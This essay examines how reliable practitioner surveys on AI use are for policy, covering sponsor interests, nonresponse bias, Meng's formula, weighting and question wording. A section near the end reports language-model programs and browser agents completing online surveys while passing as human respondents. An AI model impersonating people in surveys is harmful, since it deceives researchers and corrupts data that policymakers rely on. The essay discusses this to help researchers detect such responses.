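# How much weight surveys of clinicians, lawyers and teachers deserve in AI policy

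## What the surveys ask and how they reach policymakers

Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, medical associations, teaching unions, software companies and university researchers have sent out many questionnaires about it, and several now repeat theirs every year. A practitioner survey is a questionnaire for members of a profession about their views on AI, their use of it or its effects on their work. Clinicians, lawyers and teachers receive many of these. Regulators, ministries and AI companies read the results, partly because few other sources cover a whole profession so quickly.

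The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that more than four in five physicians use AI in their practices and 88 percent worry about losing skills. An official could use these figures to support looser rules, tighter rules, more training or no action at all.

### Who runs the surveys

In medicine and teaching, the sponsor is often a professional body or a union. The AMA describes itself as representing physicians "with a unified voice", and its release includes the finding that 85 percent of physicians want a say in decisions about adopting AI. That finding is useful to an association that speaks for doctors, however they answered the other questions. The National Education Union, a British teaching union, reported in NEU's *State of education* that 14 percent of the members it polled support the government's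 planned AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. The union has an obvious stake in how much teaching work goes to software. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for Britain's family doctors (GPs), used RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* to announce survey results and to call for investment in IT systems and for consistent national regulation.

In law, by contrast, many of the widely quoted surveys come from companies that sell technology to lawyers. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* summarises surveys by three of them: Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am. When a bar association passes on vendor figures, its members see them under the name of a professional body with nothing to sell. Clio found that 27 percent of solo practitioners and 33 percent of small firms named finding time as their biggest hurdle to new technology. It advised them to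 consolidate on one platform with AI built in, which is roughly what Clio sells. LexisNexis, a legal research company, surveys British lawyers, and the editor of its 2026 report told Today's Conveyancer that the profession was becoming "more demanding about the trust, accuracy and authority behind" AI. LexisNexis has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells authoritative legal sources.

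Research institutes and academics have less money at stake, but they do want attention. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reported a rise from 20 to 25 percent in a year. Charlotte Blease, who led the study and had just published a book, *Dr Bot*, described this as a move "from taboo to tool in British medicine" and added that doctors use the systems "because they help". Three quarters of the respondents had not used them. The sponsor's interest shows in the choice of questions and the opening sentence of the press release, though nothing in these examples suggests that anybody altered a count.

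The questionnaires are mostly short. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, by Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, describes the one behind Blease's figure. It had four sections on GPs' experiences and opinions, took three to five minutes and earned each respondent a £7.50 shopping voucher. GPs had to answer every closed question before submitting the form and could add comments at the end. Teacher Tapp, a British company that polls teachers daily, asks about more topics. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal* (2026), its questions in late 2025 covered how often teachers use AI, for which tasks, what worries them, where they get their information and which education products they know. The LexisNexis survey also asks for predictions. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* gives the shares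 of lawyers who use AI for legal research (69 percent), who depend on it to do their job (10 percent) and who believe it will change how firms bill (55 percent).

### Opinion, use and effect

People cite surveys like these for three kinds of claim. An opinion claim is about what practitioners think, a use claim about what they do with AI, and an effect claim about what AI changes. One question of each kind:

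- Opinion: "Are you concerned that insurers' use of AI is increasing refusals of treatment?" (This paraphrases an item in an AMA survey.)
- Use: Which AI tools, if any, have you "used or experimented with in your teaching practice"? (Wespieser, in *AI spy*, gives this as Teacher Tapp's wording in November 2024.)
- Effect: "Has AI reduced the hours you work?"

A survey is direct evidence of opinion, because no other record would be a better guide to what respondents think. Bad wording or an unrepresentative group of respondents can still spoil the result.

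Surveys provide only indirect evidence of AI use, because the answers depend on what respondents remember and what they count as use. Wespieser's wording covers both a teacher who tried a chatbot once and a teacher who plans every lesson with one. In principle, somebody could check the answers against records.

Surveys are usually weak evidence of AI's effects. An effect is the difference between what happened with AI and what would have happened without it, and respondents have experienced only one of the two. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports on a survey of 1,033 UK teachers. Among those who use AI, 51 percent said that it had eased their workload. Only 35 percent said that they worked fewer hours, while 55 percent worked the same hours and 4 percent worked more. Both sets of answers can be honest, since time saved on one task goes into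 another. But an official who wants to know whether AI shortens the working week could quote a half or a third, and neither figure is a measurement of hours. The choice matters because the Department for Education (DfE) is running a £23 million trial programme for AI in schools, and teacher workload is one of the tests of its success.

Many respondents also lack the information they would need to answer accurately. The North Carolina Bar Association cites a survey of professional services firms in which only 18 percent of respondents said their organisation collects figures on the return from AI. When lawyers at firms without these figures report that AI has paid off, they are relying on their impressions.

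One exception is when the effect is itself a feeling, such as exhaustion. The respondent is then the best authority on whether it has changed, though not on why. Other effects are hard to miss. For example, a solicitor who finds an invented case in a draft knows that the AI tool put it there.

Survey findings about what professionals believe tend to become claims of fact when they are published. AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials* reports that 61 percent of physicians "are concerned" that health plans' use of AI is increasing denials of prior authorization, the approval that an insurer must give before it pays for a treatment. The title of another AMA article, *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*, presents that concern as fact. Physicians see the denials, but in most cases they presumably cannot see whether software or a person made the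 decision. The Royal College of Physicians made a similar jump in *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI*, a headline based on 68 percent of doctors believing that the health service lacks the digital infrastructure. This jump is more forgivable because doctors use hospital computers every day and are partly reporting what they have seen, but an inventory of the computers would be better evidence.

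### The vocabulary of a survey

The Blease survey illustrates three sampling terms. The population is everyone the claim is about, here all GPs in the UK. The sampling frame is the list or pool from which researchers draw respondents, here the GPs registered with a professional network called the Doctors website. The network had 254,741 members of all specialties, about 65 percent of the country's registered doctors, and 25,569 GPs were active on it while the survey ran. GPs who had never joined could not be selected. The sample is the part of the frame that the researchers select or, more loosely, the people who answer, here 1,005 GPs.

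The response rate is the number of people who answer divided by the number invited. Blease and colleagues report participation and completion rates of 94 percent each, which are easily mistaken for response rates. The participation rate is the share of visitors to the survey's first page who agreed to take part (1,067 of 1,141), and the completion rate is the share of those participants who finished. Both leave out GPs who ignored the invitation. The network also runs its monthly survey to a fixed size of about 1,000, so the number of respondents doesn't measure how willing GPs were to answer.

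Government agencies sometimes consider a survey's response rate and how representative its respondents are. In a case unrelated to AI, the American Medical Association gave the US Medicare agency data from a survey of physicians' practices and a parallel survey of other health professionals. The American Society for Dermatologic Surgery reports a response rate of 9.1 percent and says the agency raised concerns about low response rates and representativeness before deciding whether to use the data in setting payment rates.

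The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would usually move a result if researchers drew a fresh random sample of the same size. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents, the usual 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the figure of 25 percent of 1,005 GPs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way. The RCP also reported that 69 percent of 305 physicians use personal access to AI tools to ask clinical questions, with a margin of about 5.2 points. These margins assume a random sample in which everybody answers, so they don't account for people who didn't respond.

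Checking a survey means comparing its answers with records. A usage log is an AI product's automatic record of its use. An electronic health record (EHR) audit log is a time-stamped record of a clinician's actions in the EHR, including which charts the clinician opened and when. Outcome data are measurements of results such as time spent, errors, patient harm, court sanctions and pupils' learning.

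### How far an answer should move a reader

Evidential weight is how far a result should move a careful reader's belief in a claim. The likelihood ratio puts a number on it:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{probability of the answer if the claim is true}}{\text{probability of the answer if the claim is false}}$$

Multiply the odds that the reader gave the claim beforehand by this ratio, and the product is the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 means that the answer should change nothing. Here is an invented example, in which most teachers answer yes to both questions and the reader starts undecided, at 50 percent:

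- "Do you use AI every week?" A majority of yeses has a 90 percent chance if most teachers do and 15 percent if they do not: ratio 6, belief rises to about 86 percent.
- "Does AI save you time?" A majority of yeses has a 90 percent chance if it does and 60 percent if it does not: ratio 1.5, belief rises to 60 percent.

The strength of a survey report that a tool saves time depends on how likely people would be to say so if it didn't. People who like a tool may well say it saves time whether or not it does, and if so, their reports are poor evidence. Surveying ten times as many of them would not help much.

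### Surveys in policy documents

On 18 December 2025 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2025) opened a call for evidence on how to regulate AI in healthcare. Its announcement cited two surveys. A survey by the Health Foundation, a charity, found in 2024 that 76 percent of NHS staff support the use of AI for patient care, which is an opinion claim. The MHRA cited a survey by the Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, for a use claim (28 percent of GPs "currently use AI tools in their clinical practice") and an opinion claim (GPs regard the lack of regulatory oversight as a major concern).

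Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that 28 percent of GPs "say they use AI tools to help with their work". The MHRA's version is slightly different: it drops "say" and changes "work" to "clinical practice", which is narrower. This hardly matters for the MHRA's purpose, which was to show that a fair number of GPs already use AI and that some want clearer rules. A true figure of 20 or 35 percent would have justified a consultation just as well. A rule whose cost depended on the number of users would need more care with the figure.

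The same survey reached the regulator a second time when the RCGP cited the joint report in its own submission to the call for evidence, to support the argument that UK regulation is fragmented. An official who counted the announcement and the submission as two pieces of evidence would be counting the same 2,100 or so GPs twice. Nuffield Trust's *AI* explains that the Trust had added its questions to the RCGP's annual GP survey because so little was known about how GPs were using the technology. The commission advising the MHRA published its recommendations in September 2026. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) gives their basis as the call for evidence, public deliberation events, professional and industry roundtables and specialist working groups.

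Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, was more careful to match its evidence to its claims. The DfE commissioned its report *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025), a study of schools and colleges that had taken up AI early. Ofsted used surveys for figures on AI use. In a DfE survey, half of responding teachers said they use generative AI. Among those who did not, 64 percent said they did not know enough about it and 35 percent were concerned about the risks. In another survey, by the education technology show Bett, 69 percent of teachers said their school had not implemented AI. Ofsted used a trial for evidence on whether AI saves time, citing its finding of a 31 percent cut in planning time. It concluded that there was little reliable evidence of any impact on learning.

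The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, has made a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It supported an Alan Turing Institute survey of nearly 1,000 doctors, in which 29 percent had used AI in the past year and 52 percent were optimistic about it. In *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, the GMC called doctors' views on AI "helpful for us as a regulator" in anticipating how to support safe adoption. That is a sensible use of findings about doctors' opinions and their use of AI. But the title of another GMC release, *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients*, is a claim about effects. It rests on more than one in four doctors reporting improvements that they said helped them provide good care. AI and better patient information systems were among the improvements they cited most, but the doctors' answers cannot be used to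 separate the effects of the two or to measure the time saved.

In the United States, the surveys reach policymakers mainly through professional bodies. When HHS (2025), the federal health department, asked for comments on how to speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care, the Texas Medical Association's reply drew on a member survey of how doctors use it, as West reports in *Keep AI in Health Care Physician-Centered, TMA Cautions Feds*. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP 2026) cited a survey in which many primary care physicians reported little or no involvement in choosing AI tools, and argued that leaving clinicians out produces technology that fits their work badly. The survey supports the claim that many physicians are not involved, which is closest to a claim about use. It does not test whether leaving them out produces worse technology, which is a claim about effects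 and quite possibly true.

Some officials don't use surveys at all. House Committee on Energy and Commerce staff relied on counts of approved devices, government inventories and published studies in *Subcommittee on Health Hearing on September 3, 2025* (2025), a background memo for a hearing on AI in health care. They cited a Senate investigation, rather than physicians' concerns, for the allegation that insurers use AI to deny prior authorization.

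The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, commissions research on the profession, including *Sole practitioners' and small firms' use of technology and innovation*. But its *Misuse of AI* (2026), which warned solicitors in August 2026 about invented citations and leaks of client information, relied on reports from senior judges, self-reports from solicitors and court judgments. A survey could have estimated how many solicitors use chatbots for legal research, but it would have been a poor way to find those who had unknowingly cited fictitious cases in court filings.

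## Who answers the surveys

A survey result describes the people who answered, but readers usually take it to describe the whole profession. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how those people came to answer. In a probability sample, researchers draw names at random from a list called the sampling frame, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. In a convenience sample, researchers take people who are easy to reach or volunteer, and nobody knows how likely any particular doctor or teacher was to be included.

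Convenience samples are common because they are cheap and somebody usually has a mailing list already. A researcher posts a link to a few professional e-mail lists, or a company writes to its customers. Researchers can also pay a marketing panel, a business that has signed up thousands of professionals and sells access to them. All of these methods miss people, and the people they miss may have something in common. For example, a legal software company's customer list leaves out lawyers who buy little software, and they probably use AI less than other lawyers do.

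People who are invited to a survey may be more likely to answer if AI interests them. This can cause nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 invited lawyers use AI, and that 20 percent of the users reply but only 10 percent of the others. The replies come from 60 users and 70 non-users, so 46 percent of respondents use AI, compared with 30 percent of those invited. Inviting 100,000 lawyers would still give 46 percent if the reply rates stayed the same.

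A recent American preprint, *Healthcare Providers' Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Adoption* (2026), has most of the warning signs. Researchers recruited clinicians through professional listservs and e-mail invitations. Of the 130 who responded, 109 completed the core of a 20-page questionnaire, and 86.9 percent agreed that generative AI is useful in current patient care. Nearly two thirds of the respondents were 50 or older. About 42 percent had received formal training in generative AI, although only 23 percent said that their organisation had begun adopting AI. Many may have sought out training themselves, which would make them an unusually keen group. The survey is decent evidence that some American clinicians like these tools and want more training, but officials can't use it to determine whether the share who find them useful is closer to 60 or 90 percent.

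### British GPs, three years running

The surveys of British GPs by Charlotte Blease's group are better documented, and the group has now run them three times. All three used Doctors.net.uk, the doctors' network described earlier, which also sells access to its members for surveys and marketing. In February 2024, Blease and colleagues found that 20 percent of 1,006 GPs had used generative AI in clinical practice. In January 2025 the figure was 25 percent of 1,005, as Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reported. By January 2026 it had reached 52 percent of 1,004, according to Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*. (That paper gives the rise since 2025 as 24 points, but 25 to 52 is 27.)

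The samples are stratified: the organisers divided GPs into groups and tried to recruit from each in proportion to its size. They used region in 2024 and 2026 and, according to the 2025 paper, age and gender in that year. Stratifying helps a sample resemble the profession, though not always closely. Half of the 2025 respondents were men, compared with 42 percent of GPs nationally. It also doesn't make a group of volunteers a random sample. The network did invite a random selection of its GPs in 2025, but most of the selection happened afterwards, when GPs decided whether to respond.

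The 2026 paper reports that 9,392 GPs logged in to the site while the survey was open and so had the chance to see the invitation. The survey was opened by 1,116 GPs and finished by 1,004, about one in nine of those who logged in. Not all the rest refused, since the survey closed at a thousand responses. But the GPs who answered could still have differed a lot from those who didn't.

The researchers acknowledge this, and their caveats have grown more specific. In 2024 they did not know whether AI enthusiasts or sceptics had been keener to answer. In 2025 they wrote that AI users may be overrepresented and that "the true number may be lower". By 2026 they had added that respondents might have strong views on AI or more free time than other GPs, and that the £7.50 voucher might appeal to some groups more than others. They also noted that some GPs may not admit to using AI while their employer's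 rules are unclear, which would make reported use too low.

In the 2025 wave, Blease and colleagues compared the 611 GPs who wrote something in the optional comment box with the 394 who didn't. About 28 percent of the commenters used generative AI, against 19 percent of the others. So among GPs who had already agreed to take part, AI users were more willing to do a little extra. This is a small piece of direct evidence for the researchers' concern that AI users are overrepresented. It doesn't prove that AI users were also more likely to open the survey, because people who have used a tool have more to say about it.

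The possibility of such a bias makes the true share of users quite uncertain. If users were twice as likely as non-users to answer in January 2026, the 522 users in the sample should count as 261, against 482 non-users, and the true share of users would be 35 percent rather than 52. The same correction would lower the 2025 figure from 25 percent to 14.

The rise in AI use is better supported. In 2025 the sample had about one user for every three non-users, and in 2026 it had slightly more users than non-users, so the ratio rose by a factor of 3.3. A change in who answered could explain all of that only if users' willingness to answer, relative to non-users', had also more than tripled within a year. It may have changed somewhat, since AI was in the news more, but a tripling is hard to believe.

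The 28 percent figure in Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI*, which the MHRA cited, comes from the RCGP's 2025 annual survey. That survey covers the profession in general, so GPs presumably did not open it out of interest in AI. The result falls between the January 2025 and January 2026 figures from Doctors.net.uk, which is mildly reassuring. But the RCGP survey asked about current use of AI tools, while Doctors.net.uk asked about any past use of generative AI, and GPs who fill in long professional surveys may be unusual in ways that affect both results.

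### Teachers: match the dates first

Surveys of American teachers offer a better test because some of them use probability samples. RAND, a research institute, keeps a standing panel of teachers recruited by random sampling. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) found that in autumn 2023, 18 percent of 1,020 panel members used AI for teaching and another 15 percent had tried it at least once. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) found that in spring 2024, 25 percent of teachers had used AI for planning or teaching that school year. For the *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), commissioned by the broadcaster NPR, the polling company Ipsos questioned 545 teachers in April and May 2026 through its KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits at random from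 home addresses. Of the teachers questioned, 62 percent had used AI to help with their work as a teacher.

Two other surveys relied on whoever chose to answer, as far as their published accounts show. TPT, an online marketplace where teachers buy and sell classroom materials, polled 11,500 people, presumably mostly its own users. Kelly's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* reports that 80 percent said they used generative AI in their classrooms. *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI*, by Rakisheva, Lindgren and Verschueren, reports that 68 percent of the teachers who completed the survey had used AI in the past 12 months. The Illinois results were not weighted to adjust for differences between the respondents and the state's teachers.

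| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diliberti and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 1,020 US teachers | Uses AI for teaching, or has tried it | 33% (18% + 15%) |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Spring 2024 | 9,126 US teachers of English, maths or science | Used for planning or teaching this school year | 25% |
| Rakisheva and colleagues | Late 2025 | Nearly 900 Illinois teachers | Used in the past 12 months | 68% |
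| TPT poll, in Kelly | For TPT's 2026 report | 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff worldwide | Has tried it at least once | 80% |
| Ipsos | April–May 2026 | 545 US teachers | Has ever used it for work | 62% |

Most of the gap between the 80 percent in TPT's volunteer survey and RAND's 25 percent has nothing to do with volunteering. The surveys are about two years apart, and AI use grew quickly in between. Kaufman and colleagues also warn against comparing RAND's 25 percent directly with its earlier 18 percent, because the two samples cover somewhat different teachers.

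The fairest comparison for TPT is Ipsos, which asked at roughly the same time. The gap between them is 18 points, and several other differences help explain it. TPT's respondents came from around the world, and 19 percent of them were administrators or support staff. Its 80 percent also includes 22 percent who had tried AI only once or twice. Someone who tried a chatbot once last year might choose "once or twice" if a survey offered it, but answer no when asked simply whether they had used AI for work. Without that group, 58 percent of TPT's respondents used AI regularly or occasionally. In the Ipsos poll, 53 percent used it for planning or administration at least one day a week. The measures differ, but the figures are close enough to suggest that TPT's huge volunteer sample was not badly wrong about habitual use.

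The Illinois figure is only 6 points above the Ipsos one, about the most that chance alone would usually produce with samples of these sizes. Illinois may also differ from the country as a whole. The teacher surveys therefore give some reason to think that surveys of volunteers overstate AI use, perhaps by 5 to 15 points, but they don't support anything like a tripling. By comparison, the share of teachers who had at least tried AI rose by about 29 points between RAND's survey in autumn 2023 and the Ipsos poll, though RAND also asked different questions.

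Probability samples have nonresponse too. Ipsos and RAND choose whom to invite, but they can't make anybody join a panel or answer a questionnaire. Their main protection is that people join before they know the questions, so a teacher who signed up to answer polls about politics and shopping did not join because of AI.

### Why a large sample can still be badly wrong

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how the error of a survey depends on who answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a population in which each person either answers or doesn't. Let $R$ be 1 for people who answer and 0 for everyone else, and let $Y$ be 1 for people who use AI and 0 for those who don't. The share of the population that answers is $f$. The error of the survey is the average of $Y$ among respondents minus its average in the whole population, and a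 line of algebra shows that this equals the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting that gives

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people respond and what they would answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those answers. Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. The formula is an identity, so it holds for every survey if people answer truthfully. In a random sample with full response, $\rho$ differs from zero only by chance and is very small when the population is large, but in a volunteer sample it need not be small.

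In a hypothetical survey, 1,700 of one million doctors volunteer to respond. Of the full million, 70 percent use AI, and the correlation between using AI and responding is 0.01.

- The share responding is $f = 0.0017$, so $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ is about 24.2.
- The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.458.
- The error is $0.01 \times 24.2 \times 0.458 = 0.111$, or about 11 points.

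The survey would report 81 percent instead of 70. Its nominal margin of error, from the formula in the previous section, would be about 2 points. A reader would wrongly conclude that the true figure lay between 79 and 83 percent.

Meng also converts the damage into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen respondents who would give an error of the same typical size. To a close approximation it is

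$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

By this measure, the association's 1,700 responses to the invented survey are equivalent to 17 for estimating how many doctors use AI.

A correlation of 0.01 is substantial in this example, although presentations of this result tend to shock readers by treating it as tiny. The 1,700 respondents would include about 1,379 users and 321 non-users. About 1.97 in every thousand users would have answered, against 1.07 in every thousand non-users, so users were 1.8 times as likely to take part. The correlation can't get very high when so few people respond. Even if every respondent used AI, it would be only 0.027. Meng warns against judging by intuition whether $\rho$ is small. Most readers will find it easier to ask how much more likely AI users would have to be to respond than non-users to produce a given error, and whether that seems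 likely. A factor of 1.8 is plausible for a voluntary survey with AI in its title.

More responses of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. With 17,000 volunteers and the same difference in keenness, the survey would still show 81 percent, but the nominal margin of error would shrink to 0.6 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us surer of a wrong result.

His real example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey of voters, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the pollsters. He calculated that, with that correlation, the answers of 1 percent of all eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as informative as those of 400 random respondents. According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), the 2024 edition of a similar survey still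 misjudged Trump's vote by more than ten standard errors in some of the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. In small-sample states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors were within the usual range.

Researchers can measure $\rho$ in these cases because election results show the true answer. They cannot measure it from a survey alone, because the data include only people who responded. There is no official count of AI use among doctors or teachers, so the best a reader can do is try a few plausible values of $\rho$, as with the GPs above, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

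### What weighting repairs

Pollsters usually weight their results, counting some answers more than others. If women make up 58 percent of GPs but only 50 percent of respondents, counting each woman's answer as 1.16 and each man's as 0.84 corrects the proportion of women in the sample. Pollsters can do the same for age, region or anything else they know for both the sample and the profession.

Weighting can make little difference, as in the January 2026 GP survey. Men were overrepresented and used generative AI more than women (56 against 49 percent), so the unweighted figure of 52 percent should be slightly too high. Weighting the published figures by sex lowers it by less than half a point. Use varied more by age, from 67 percent of GPs aged 35 or under to 36 percent of those aged 56 or over, but weighting by age, with the two middle age bands merged, still gives about 51 percent. The changes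 are small because the sample was already close to the GMC's register.

Weighting does not correct for AI users' greater keenness to respond. If women aged 36 to 45 who use AI are twice as likely to respond as those who don't, weighting multiplies both groups by the same number and leaves the imbalance unchanged. It corrects a sample only where respondents and non-respondents with the same recorded characteristics would give similar answers. Doctors' age and region can be checked against a register, but no register covers their interest in AI. AI use ranged from 32 percent in the smallest practices to 58 percent in the largest, but the researchers could not weight by practice size because they had no UK-wide figures for it.

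Ipsos weighted its teachers by gender, age, ethnicity, education, income, region and whether they lived in a metropolitan area. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, so Ipsos widened its margin of error from about 4.2 to 5.0 points. The wider margin does not account for bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual effective sample size reflects only the unevenness of the weights and leaves out any remaining selection bias.

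The best real tests of survey accuracy come from COVID-19 vaccination, because survey estimates can be checked against official counts. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* recounts that two very large US surveys overestimated vaccine uptake in May 2021 by 14 and 17 percentage points, while a much smaller one by Axios and Ipsos overestimated it by 5. The gap was wider in India. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey of Facebook users with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37 points on average even after weighting, while another survey with a median of 2,700 respondents was off by 14.

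These results were not unusual. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for adults under 60. The median error was 9.8 points, and in 29 of the surveys the error was larger than chance would explain. Most of those 29 surveys gave figures that were too high. Nonresponse may not be the only cause, since some respondents may have misreported their vaccinations. Still, a reader could reasonably allow for an error of about 10 points either way in a survey's figure, and AI surveys of a single profession have been checked far less than vaccination surveys.

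### The case for using volunteers anyway

Volunteer surveys are fast and cheap. Researchers used Doctors.net.uk to survey a thousand GPs in under three weeks, for about £7,500 in vouchers plus whatever the network charged. Because the network checks members' registration with the GMC, the researchers also knew the answers came from accounts belonging to registered doctors.

A general-population panel would be unlikely to match that. The GMC's register lists 72,106 GPs, a little over one in a thousand British adults, so even a panel of 50,000 would contain only about 70. Ipsos found 545 teachers in its American panel because teaching is such a large occupation. For smaller professions, a volunteer survey is often the only realistic option at present.

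Doctors, solicitors and, in many places, teachers need a licence or registration to practise, so regulators hold nearly complete lists of them. A regulator could draw a few thousand names at random, follow up with the people who don't reply and compare the late responders with the early ones. This would cost more and take longer than surveying volunteers, and many practitioners would still not reply. But it would show how many didn't respond, and a few hundred answers collected this way could be more useful than thousands from volunteers.

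The strongest defence of large biased samples comes from Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*. They have a stake in the argument because they helped to run the American version of the Facebook survey that overestimated vaccination. Critics had calculated that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were worth no more than 20 random ones. Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that it overestimated vaccination, but argue that its purpose was to detect changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either. For example, a survey that is always 15 points too high still shows a rise when there is one.

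They tested this by ranking the American states by vaccination rate. On the critics' chosen date in March 2021, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the Facebook survey did, and by summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. So the same data could be as accurate as a random sample of thousands for comparing states but only as accurate as one of 20 people for estimating a national level. Meng had made the related point that data quality depends on what the data is used for.

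This supports some uses of practitioner surveys. The growth in AI use among GPs and the gap between young and old GPs are both comparisons, so they are more trustworthy than the 52 percent itself. But this depends on the bias staying steady, and it didn't entirely do so even in the vaccination survey, which critics found had overstated how fast uptake was rising. The bias could also shift in surveys about AI, because the people who find them interesting may change from a few hobbyists to half the profession as the tools spread.

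A change in survey method can also look like a trend. NPR and Ipsos have polled teachers since 2018, but the 2018 and 2019 polls used volunteers and the later ones use the random panel. Ipsos warns readers to consider this when comparing years. Anyone who charts a series of surveys should check whether the sampling changed, though few press releases make that easy.

### Answers written by AI

Westwood (2025) argues in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that researchers can no longer assume a person filled in an online survey. Westwood built a program that used a language model to answer surveys by itself, and its answers were coherent and plausible enough to pass as human. Panels pay people per survey, so anyone who can automate the answers has a financial reason to do so.

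Whether many people do so is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the threat and treat distinct risks as one. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

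Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* describes a direct count of survey responses containing text that a human probably didn't write. These made up fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, which had more suspect responses than the other 12 combined. Prolific funded this study too and built the detection tool, so it has an interest in showing that most panels are clean and that its tool works. Still, the difference between companies suggests that the choice of supplier matters more than any general contamination rate.

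If 1 percent of responses are fake, they can move a percentage by at most about 1 point, which is small beside the other errors in this section. If 16 percent are fake, they can move it by up to 16 points, but only if the fake answers all lean the same way.

A milder problem is that some real respondents have a chatbot write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments on this that recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, timing and switches between browser tabs. Asking people not to use AI and changing the survey's length both had relatively little effect. Blocking copy and paste made the data worse on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers also tested AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity that operate a web browser. The agents' behaviour varied, but they often disclosed that they were AI and declined surveys meant for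 people. This is a weak safeguard, because someone who wants the money can look for an agent that will complete the survey. The paper's recommendations include keystroke tracking, open-ended attention checks and asking respondents directly whether they used AI.

Some practitioner surveys are much more exposed to fake responses than others. On Doctors.net.uk, each response comes from a verified account, and each account can answer only once, so one person can't easily pose as many GPs. The network used no further fraud detection in 2025. A GP could have a chatbot fill in the form, but has little reason to, since it is mostly tick-boxes and takes five minutes. The comments GPs wrote that year averaged 13 words. An open link that pays anyone who claims to be a nurse or a teacher is much easier to abuse, and the organiser may be unable to tell who replied, or whether a person replied at all.

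## How questions and definitions change the result

A survey of the same people can produce very different figures for AI use, depending on what it counts. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that, of 5,512 people surveyed, 63.5 percent had used generative AI at some point, 51.8 percent had used it for work and 37.4 percent had used it in the week before they answered. A headline writer could call any of these the rate of AI use, although the highest and lowest differ by 26 points.

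Most practitioner surveys reach the public as one figure, without the question respondents were asked. The American Medical Association published its main survey questions in 2026, so readers can see which answers produced its best-known figure.

### The AMA's 81 percent

The AMA announced in a press release that 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices, compared with 38 percent in 2023. According to the full report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the AMA gave physicians a list of 17 uses, such as summarising research or drafting visit notes, and asked which they "currently incorporate into your practice". Seventy-two percent named at least one, and another 9 percent were uncertain which uses their practice offers. The AMA added the two groups together and labelled the total "awareness or use" in the report, but "use" in the press release.

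| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain what the practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| "Awareness or use" (first two rows) | – | 66% | 81% |

Some of the uncertain physicians probably do use AI, but the answers don't show how many. The American think tank EIG (2026) points out that workers may not know that their specialised software contains AI, and a doctor whose records system suggests billing codes could easily be one of them. The US Census Bureau has the same problem in its business survey, where about 10 to 11 percent of respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, treats those answers as a gap in knowledge, not as adoption.

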